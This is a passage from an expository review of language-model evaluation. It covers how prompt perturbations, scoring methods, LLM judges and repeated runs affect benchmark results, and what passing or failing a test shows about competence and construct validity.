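| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Average of the six | 3.22 | 5.53 |

Claude's largest drop, 6.49 points, comes from extra spaces, while GPT-5's, 9.32 points, comes from typing errors. Taking the worst of several results inflates the drop when scores vary by chance. If none of six changes had any effect, but each measured score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of the six would still average about 1.3 points below the true score.

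Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change alters the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open models, not Claude or GPT-5, and includes any case in which two models trade places on one benchmark. Some of the models had similar scores on the original questions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 64.7%, so a small random difference on one benchmark could reverse their order.

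Rank correlation measures how much the order changed, and is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation, but only 0.67 with quotation marks around the prompt and 0.63 with line breaks.

### Splitting the variance

A drop in average accuracy doesn't show how often individual answers change. Brittlebench therefore has a second measure, called brittleness. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly in version $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of all these results splits into two parts:

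$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\bar Y_i\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{within questions}},$$

where $\bar Y_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model gets right. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each worded in four versions. It gets the first right in all four versions and the second right in two. Six of its eight answers are right, so the total variance is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The variance is 0 within the first question and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ within the second, so the average is 0.125. The remaining 0.0625 is the variance between the questions. Brittleness is the within-question share of the total variance, $0.125/0.1875$, or two thirds.

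A model that guessed on the second question, regardless of wording, could produce the same results. A researcher would have to run each version several times to tell the two explanations apart. If the wording matters, the model should keep succeeding on the same two versions and failing on the other two, but if it is guessing, the versions it succeeds on should change from run to run.

Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt only once, so their measure of the effect of the changes also includes any variation between runs. They acknowledge this and describe the measure as an upper limit. By this measure, the altered prompts account for about half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for Claude and GPT-5.

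Brittleness also depends on how many questions a model consistently gets right or wrong. Suppose two models each answer 2 of 100 questions correctly in only half the versions. The first model always gets the other 98 right, while the second always gets 50 of them right and 48 wrong. The variance within questions is 0.005 for both, but the total variance is 0.0099 for the first and 0.2499 for the second. Brittleness is therefore 51% for the first model and 2% for the second, although both are equally unstable. This may help explain why brittleness exceeds 50% on MMLU, where Romanou and colleagues think many models have reached similar levels.

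### Correct answers marked wrong

Some earlier studies found much larger effects than Brittlebench did from changing only a prompt's format. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. Hua and colleagues report that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters can completely reverse the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC.

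Hua and colleagues suspected a problem with the scoring. A common method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as its choice, without using the model's written reply. Some of the prompts they tested call for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will probably start with "I", so the probability of an immediate "B" may be a poor guide to which option it would pick. Scoring can also be too strict with written answers. If the expected answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a word-matching score gives it only half credit.

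They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, the option labels, but not the question itself. The researchers scored the answers both by the usual fixed rules and with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question and judged whether the tested model's reply matched the correct answer.

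On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across the templates fell from 28 percentage points with the usual scoring to 0.5 with the judge. It also fell for older models, from 14 points to 2 for Llama 2 7B. This suggests that newer models had not simply outgrown the earlier instability.

The models' ranking also became more stable, though not equally on every test. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, followed by the results of a human check.

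| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model as judge | Same human verdict for all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues emphasise a higher correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three proprietary models. Adding models that are clearly stronger than the rest can raise a rank correlation even if the order of the weaker ones still changes.

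Fixed rules can also work well if they allow for different ways of writing an answer. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, where the usual scoring already recognised equivalent formulas, the rank correlation was 0.96 both with those rules and with the judge.

### Unreadable answers in Brittlebench

Brittlebench scores multiple-choice tests by looking for a letter that the model has placed inside a special tag, rather than by using answer probabilities. This method can miss a correct answer in the wrong format. When Romanou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B solved examples and put quotation marks around the prompt, it scored 10.67%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no letter that the program could read.

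A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out the questions for which the program couldn't find an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell 2.8 points, from 92.0% on the original questions to 89.2% with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces. The average loss for the same three changes in the main results was 5.1 points. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from unreadable answers, because the separate analysis also pools all the questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight.

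An altered prompt can also introduce errors into a model's answer without affecting its approach to the problem. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the broken words into its program, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the program wouldn't run. A user would still receive faulty code, but the drop in score doesn't mean that the model had lost the ability to solve nearly all of the tasks.

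### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students check answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions across all six benchmarks, but on only 52% of those from GPQA.

Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness. But the results also mean that at least one template changed the verdict on 27% of the questions overall and on nearly half of the GPQA questions. This is a strict test, because a question counts as changed if even one of its 12 verdicts differs. Still, it shows that average accuracy can stay steady while many answers change. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's average accuracy barely moved, while 14% of the questions in the human check changed verdict at least once.

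In another example from Tran, a program replaced words in the ARC questions with others that people easily confuse with them. Each model's average accuracy hardly changed, but about fifty of its answers did. If 25 answers become correct and 25 become wrong, the average stays the same. These changes matter to someone who needs a reliable answer to one question, though perhaps not to someone comparing two models.

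The results of Brittlebench and *Flaw or Artifact?* also agree better when rewording and misspelling are considered separately. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested only new instructions and formats, not misspellings. In Brittlebench, paraphrases lowered most models' scores far less than any other group of changes did. Apart from GPT-5, no model lost more than 1.18 points to its worst paraphrase, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved. The Brittlebench paper suggests that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

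GPT-5 is the exception, with a loss of 5.66 points from paraphrasing, but there are reasons to doubt that wording caused it. GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points from each of ten quite different changes, from merging words to adding a persona. It lost 3.68 points from spaces around punctuation, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Such similar losses from unrelated changes could have a common cause in the set-up. The paraphrasing loss also varied between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

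### Asking the same question twice

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites evidence that replies can vary even when a model always picks its most likely next word, and on hosted services that users expect to be deterministic. If a study runs each prompt only once, this variation can look like an effect of wording.

Repeating the runs reduces the problem but can't remove all the uncertainty in a benchmark score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses results from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between problems and $\mu_w$ the average variance between runs of the same problem. With $n$ problems and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the score is

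$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term, so they can reduce the variance by a factor of at most $1 + \mu_w/\sigma_b^2$. In the earlier example with two questions, if all the variation within questions came from chance, this factor would be $1 + 0.125/0.0625 = 3$. When the only limit is the number of answers generated, it is better to run more problems once each than to repeat the same ones. Repeated runs become worthwhile when new problems take a lot of work to write and check. They are also needed to measure $\mu_w$.

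*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that improving the prompts and the program that reads the answers corrected systematic errors, but results still varied between runs. Tests therefore need repeated runs even when scoring improves.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used repeats to examine Hua and colleagues' remedy. If researchers use a language model as a judge, its verdicts may depend on the wording of its own instructions. They gave 880 items to 25 judges, with two differently worded instructions for each item. One pair asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge received both instructions twice. They then calculated

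$$\Delta = J_{\text{reworded}} - J_{\text{repeated}},$$

where $J_{\text{reworded}}$ is how often the judge gives the same verdict under both wordings, and $J_{\text{repeated}}$ is how often it gives the same verdict to an identical prompt. A negative value means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording. If a judge often gives different verdicts on an identical prompt, its agreement is already low, and rewording the prompt can't lower it much further. They therefore draw no conclusions from results where $J_{\text{repeated}}$ is below 0.90.

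Rewording reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, and they consider the reduction practically important on two. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that new instructions could change a judge's usual verdict, on two of ten questions for one model and three of ten for another, but ten questions is a very small sample.

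These results weaken the case for using judges everywhere more than they weaken Hua and colleagues' findings. Deciding whether a reply matches a known answer is easier than rating coherence, and their judge agreed closely with the students. The choice of judge still had some effect. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the ARC questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers.

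### Newer models and longer reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and more reasoning might help a model recover the intended question. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss fell only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, once with reasoning switched off and once with it set to high effort. In 10% of the words, they either replaced one character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped it with the next letter. The table shows average results across four benchmarks that test reading, common sense and school mathematics.

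| Model | Original | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points at high reasoning effort and by 9.3 points with reasoning off. The test used only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the 5.7-point gap between the model's two scores on the mistyped questions is about two standard errors. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes typing errors more harmful, and there is no sign that reasoning removes the problem.

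Some of the loss may come from questions that no longer have the expected answer. Zhu and colleagues found that altered numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K. If a typing error turns 48 into 49, even a perfect solver will get a different result. In their tests of smaller models, filler words such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm, although they also made the prompt longer.

Longer reasoning also has mixed effects on how models respond to rewording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's performance from images and a written instruction. When the instruction was paraphrased, reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compares the brands that models recommend when a shopper asks for the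 same thing in different words. The lists overlapped less than when the shopper repeated the question word for word, and raising reasoning effort from low to high changed the overlap by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shopping question can have many good answers, so a different list isn't necessarily worse.

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4 on logic problems, which have a single correct answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on logically equivalent versions of problems about what is in front of or behind what. Low reasoning effort raised accuracy on the original versions by 20.6 points over no reasoning. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered over 99% of both versions correctly on problems up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, it got 94% of the originals right but only 65% of the equivalent versions. It had not run out of room to reason,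 and it wrote slightly more on the versions that were harder for it.

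## What failing or passing such a test says about ability

GPT-5.4 did much worse on the equivalent versions of the largest logic problems, so it makes errors that a change of form shouldn't cause. This result doesn't show how often users will see such errors, because few of them pose problems that large. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can't reason about what is in front of what, because the model solved nearly all the smaller problems in both versions. We need different evidence to show that a model errs on some input, that it errs at a certain rate in use, and that it lacks an ability.

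### From one error to a missing ability

One valid example disproves a claim that a model never fails. An example is valid only if the expected answer is still correct after the input is changed, which was often not the case for the reviews that BAE rewrote. One valid example may also be all that a security team needs, if an attacker could submit the same input repeatedly.

Estimating how often a model errs in use requires inputs that resemble what its users submit. Suppose the inputs fall into several kinds. If $w_k$ is the share of inputs of kind $k$ and $e_k$ is the model's error rate on them, the overall error rate is

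$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k.$$

A classifier that errs on 5% of clean messages and 30% of mistyped ones would have an overall error rate of $0.96 \times 5 + 0.04 \times 30 = 6\%$ if 4% of messages were mistyped, and 15% if 40% were. A perturbation test can estimate the 30% error rate if its typing errors resemble real ones, but researchers have to get the share of mistyped messages from real traffic.

Unaltered test questions can be unrepresentative too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Pupils sit it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

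The claim that a model lacks an ability is the hardest to support, because a model that has the ability might fail for another reason. Write $C$ for "the model has the ability" and $F$ for "it fails the test". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{not } C \mid F)}{\Pr(C \mid F)} = \frac{\Pr(F \mid \text{not } C)}{\Pr(F \mid C)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{not } C)}{\Pr(C)}.$$

How strongly a failure counts against an ability depends on the failure rate of models without the ability divided by the failure rate of models with it. In an invented example, models without the ability fail 90% of the time, and models with it fail 60% of the time because they mishandle the answer format. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by only 1.5. If a simpler format cuts the second rate to 3%, a failure multiplies the odds by 30. Researchers therefore need to know how often a model with the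 ability would fail their test.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form, and most people lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because their memory is limited. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

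Psychologists can test whether a failure reflects a missing ability or some other obstacle by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies who drop their toys may understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. In experiments that required only looking, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. The same approach can confirm a difference in ability. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

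*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) extends the argument to language models. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, and describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide this capacity.

- **Extra demands of the task.** Hu and Frank tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. The question also tests whether the model can make explicit judgements about grammar.
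- **Too little computation.** Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few rounds of internal computation, the model preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".
- **Interference inside the model.** Small networks trained on clock arithmetic developed a general method for it while still holding memorised answers. The memorised answers continued to cause errors until further training removed them.

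### Slips and patterns of failure

A person who can do arithmetic may still add up a bill wrongly in a noisy restaurant, and a model may likewise fail a test of an ability it has. But a model's defenders could excuse every failure this way by calling the test unfair. For some results to count against the ability, researchers need to say in advance which obstacle they suspect and what should happen when they remove it.

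If the obstacle caused the failure, removing it without giving away the answers should restore performance on new items. Phi-2's drop in performance on new numbers disappeared when a computer did its arithmetic, so the drop is weak evidence about whether it could choose the right calculations. If performance doesn't recover, the model is more likely to lack the ability, although the cause may be another obstacle that nobody has thought of.

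Consistent errors are better evidence of a missing ability than occasional ones. A speaker who says "swimmed" once will usually say "swam" the next time, but one who says "swimmed" every time probably hasn't learned "swam". ESIM answered "entailment" for nearly every pair of sentences with shared words. Such regular errors suggest that the network had learned a rule instead of comparing meanings.

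Whether something is an obstacle depends on which ability the test is supposed to measure. An irrelevant clause about small kiwis is an obstacle in a test of addition, but coping with it is exactly what a test should measure if the aim is to find out whether a model can work out which quantities matter. A model that repeatedly subtracts the small kiwis may therefore be able to add but be poor at understanding word problems.

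Researchers disagree about a similar case involving letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was reordered, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible, since people with the new alphabet in front of them have little trouble counting. Researchers can test the explanation by giving models a counting tool, which should restore their performance if it is right.

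A critic could still object that an ability that fails so easily is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that interference doesn't make a method less general if researchers can isolate the part of the network that carries it out. This answer works for clock arithmetic, where researchers did isolate that part, but it is weaker for large language models, where researchers have seldom traced a failure to a working method that something else suppressed. The answer also matters little to the model's users, because a mistranslated message is equally wrong whether or not the model had the ability to translate it correctly.

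Firestone's own example of a failure that no excuse can explain shows how hard it is to rule out an ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone saw no obvious obstacle that would keep the networks from showing the ability if they had it. They had the same two possible answers as people, and even ducklings can do similar tasks.

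In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the set, using 28,000 training examples and a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Firestone had called an earlier solution from this team inefficient brute force. Funke and colleagues reply that people appear to need only six examples because they bring a lifetime of seeing to the task.

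Kim and colleagues' networks failed to learn the relation, but a network of the same general type later learned it. The failure therefore shows a limit of the networks as trained rather than of the whole design. Similar caution applies when a test trains a language model further on a few challenge items, since the training may create an ability instead of revealing one.

### A fair comparison with people

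A human score can show how often a competent solver would fail a test, but only if people and models take it under comparable conditions. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

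Comparing people with models also requires giving both the same possible answers. Some image networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but this is less absurd than it looks because they can't answer "black and white bars". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restricted choice, and they picked the network's label more often than chance.

The test material also shouldn't favour either people or models. In one study, people's accuracy fell abruptly when a small piece of a photograph shrank below a critical size, while a network's fell gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing the network, its accuracy fell abruptly too. A fair comparison can therefore mean giving people and models different material, much as psychologists reward rats with water and children with stickers.

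Researchers have to measure how people actually perform. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. People, unlike algorithms, get tired over a long test, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out. They also bring background knowledge that they can't set aside. In Jia and Liang's test, a random distractor lowered people's scores by about three points, so a perfect score would have been the wrong standard for models.

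### What a pass shows

If a model passes a test, it can handle those items under those conditions. How much further the result reaches depends on how the researchers chose the items. Suppose a model makes no errors on $n$ inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If its true error rate were $e$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

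After 300 randomly sampled inputs without an error, researchers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A service that handles a million messages could still make nearly 10,000 errors, and an attacker needs to find only one. A deliberate search that finds no errors doesn't support even this limit on the error rate, because its attempts aren't a random sample and the search may have been weak.

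A pass may also apply only to the kind of change that the model was trained on. After training on keyboard errors, the charCNN translator handled text with swapped letters as badly as before. Funke and colleagues found something similar in a simpler task, when they trained a network to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline. It got 99.95% right on new pictures of the same kind, compared with 88% for people. Without further training, the network also did well on curved outlines and outlines with more sides. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour of the lines or varied their width. People scored about 91% with white lines instead of black ones.

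A person would naturally check for a closed outline by following the line around. Funke and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by training a second network that could use only small patches of each picture, so it couldn't follow a whole outline. It still reached nearly 90%, mainly by detecting loose ends on short lines. The first network seems to have used a different method, since it correctly classified pictures that the second got wrong. Funke and colleagues do not conclude that the first network had no concept of a closed outline, because its failures on the variants could have other causes.

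Designers often leave such shortcuts in a test without noticing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a well-known case in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. A system that identified skin cancer from photographs relied partly on whether they showed a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Researchers can guard against a suspected shortcut by adding items on which it leads to the wrong answer, such as harmless growths photographed beside rulers.

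An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a shortcut, though. Millière and Rathkopf object to dismissing a model's success just because it works differently from a person. A model that correctly adds numbers of every size can add, whatever steps it uses. The ruler is a bad cue because it stops working on other photographs.

### Construct validity

A reliable score can still mislead if the test measures something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality a test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which they can't observe directly.

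Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined, built and justified its benchmark.

| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
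| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Estimated uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions that authors gave, 47.8% were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because the experts' judgements varied. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting to a conference.

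Bean and colleagues, who use GSM8K as a worked example, consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument before anyone treats its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Anyone who concludes from the drops in scores on GSM-Symbolic that language models can't reason needs to make such an argument too.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that a test can be valid for one claim and not for another because validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, and more ambitious interpretations need more evidence. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives in moral dilemmas. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. The reversals showed that the original answers were poor evidence of moral values. Perturbation tests can therefore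 check both how robust a model is and what other tests measure.

Researchers can also compare how different tests rank the same models. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with a benchmark for something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of these in their main analysis. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Having the same answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than being meant to measure the same thing.

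One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct reply is that the question can't be answered. A model that replies "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may simply be bad at working out what the text implies. For each benchmark $b$ that they suspected of having the wrong label, Desai and colleagues calculated

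$$R_b = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{other concept}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{stated concept}},$$

where $\overline{|\rho|}$ is the average strength of the rank correlation between $b$ and the benchmarks for a concept. For BBQ's accuracy score, with reasoning as the other concept and bias as the stated one, $R_b$ was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Its rankings therefore resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests.

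This is suggestive rather than conclusive because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, strong models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can rank models alike while measuring different things. Results from the bias tests also agree poorly with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several separate problems. But the gym question gives an independent reason to think that BBQ's accuracy score depends on reasoning.

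### Understating and overstating ability

Drawing too strong a conclusion from a failed test also does practical harm. Bowman calls making models look less capable than they are "underclaiming". He criticises how researchers cite results from outdated models, results from tests built out of a model's errors, and a 2020 argument by Bender and Koller. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of meaning. But the argument doesn't show how well such a system will translate or answer questions, and later papers have cited it as if it did.

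Bowman thinks underclaiming damages researchers' credibility with companies, funders and journalists, so playing down a system's abilities to discourage harmful uses can backfire. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. He expects large effects on education, medicine and law, along with more effective surveillance and misinformation. He also takes seriously the possibility that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe, and he thinks people are unlikely to prepare for abilities they believe are far off.

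Bowman also accepts that the opposite mistake, exaggerating what models can do, can encourage reckless deployment where errors do serious harm. Desai and colleagues' results show one way this could happen. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. If the score mainly reflects reasoning, a model could improve on it without becoming less biased, and a buyer might let the model screen job applicants because its score improved.

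Bowman documents the misleading citations well, but he offers no case of a company that ignored a warning because researchers had understated what its system could do, so his argument about credibility is plausible but unproven. Which mistake does more harm also depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model's translations has more to fear from an overestimate, while a government preparing for automated misinformation has more to fear from an underestimate. A general lean towards pessimism or optimism can't correct for this, because the same test results may reach both.

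Bowman asks researchers to disclose when a test was designed to trick a model. He also wants anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed and whether it is much weaker than the best current ones. He deliberately sets no matching rule for successes, because developers will try to reproduce those in the next generation of models and have no reason to reproduce the failures. This is a good reason to expect successes to hold for newer models, but not for new inputs. Funke and colleagues' network, for example, lost its nearly perfect score when the line colour changed. People who report a success should therefore also state which changes they tried, how hard they searched for errors, and whether the model had trained on changes of the same kind.
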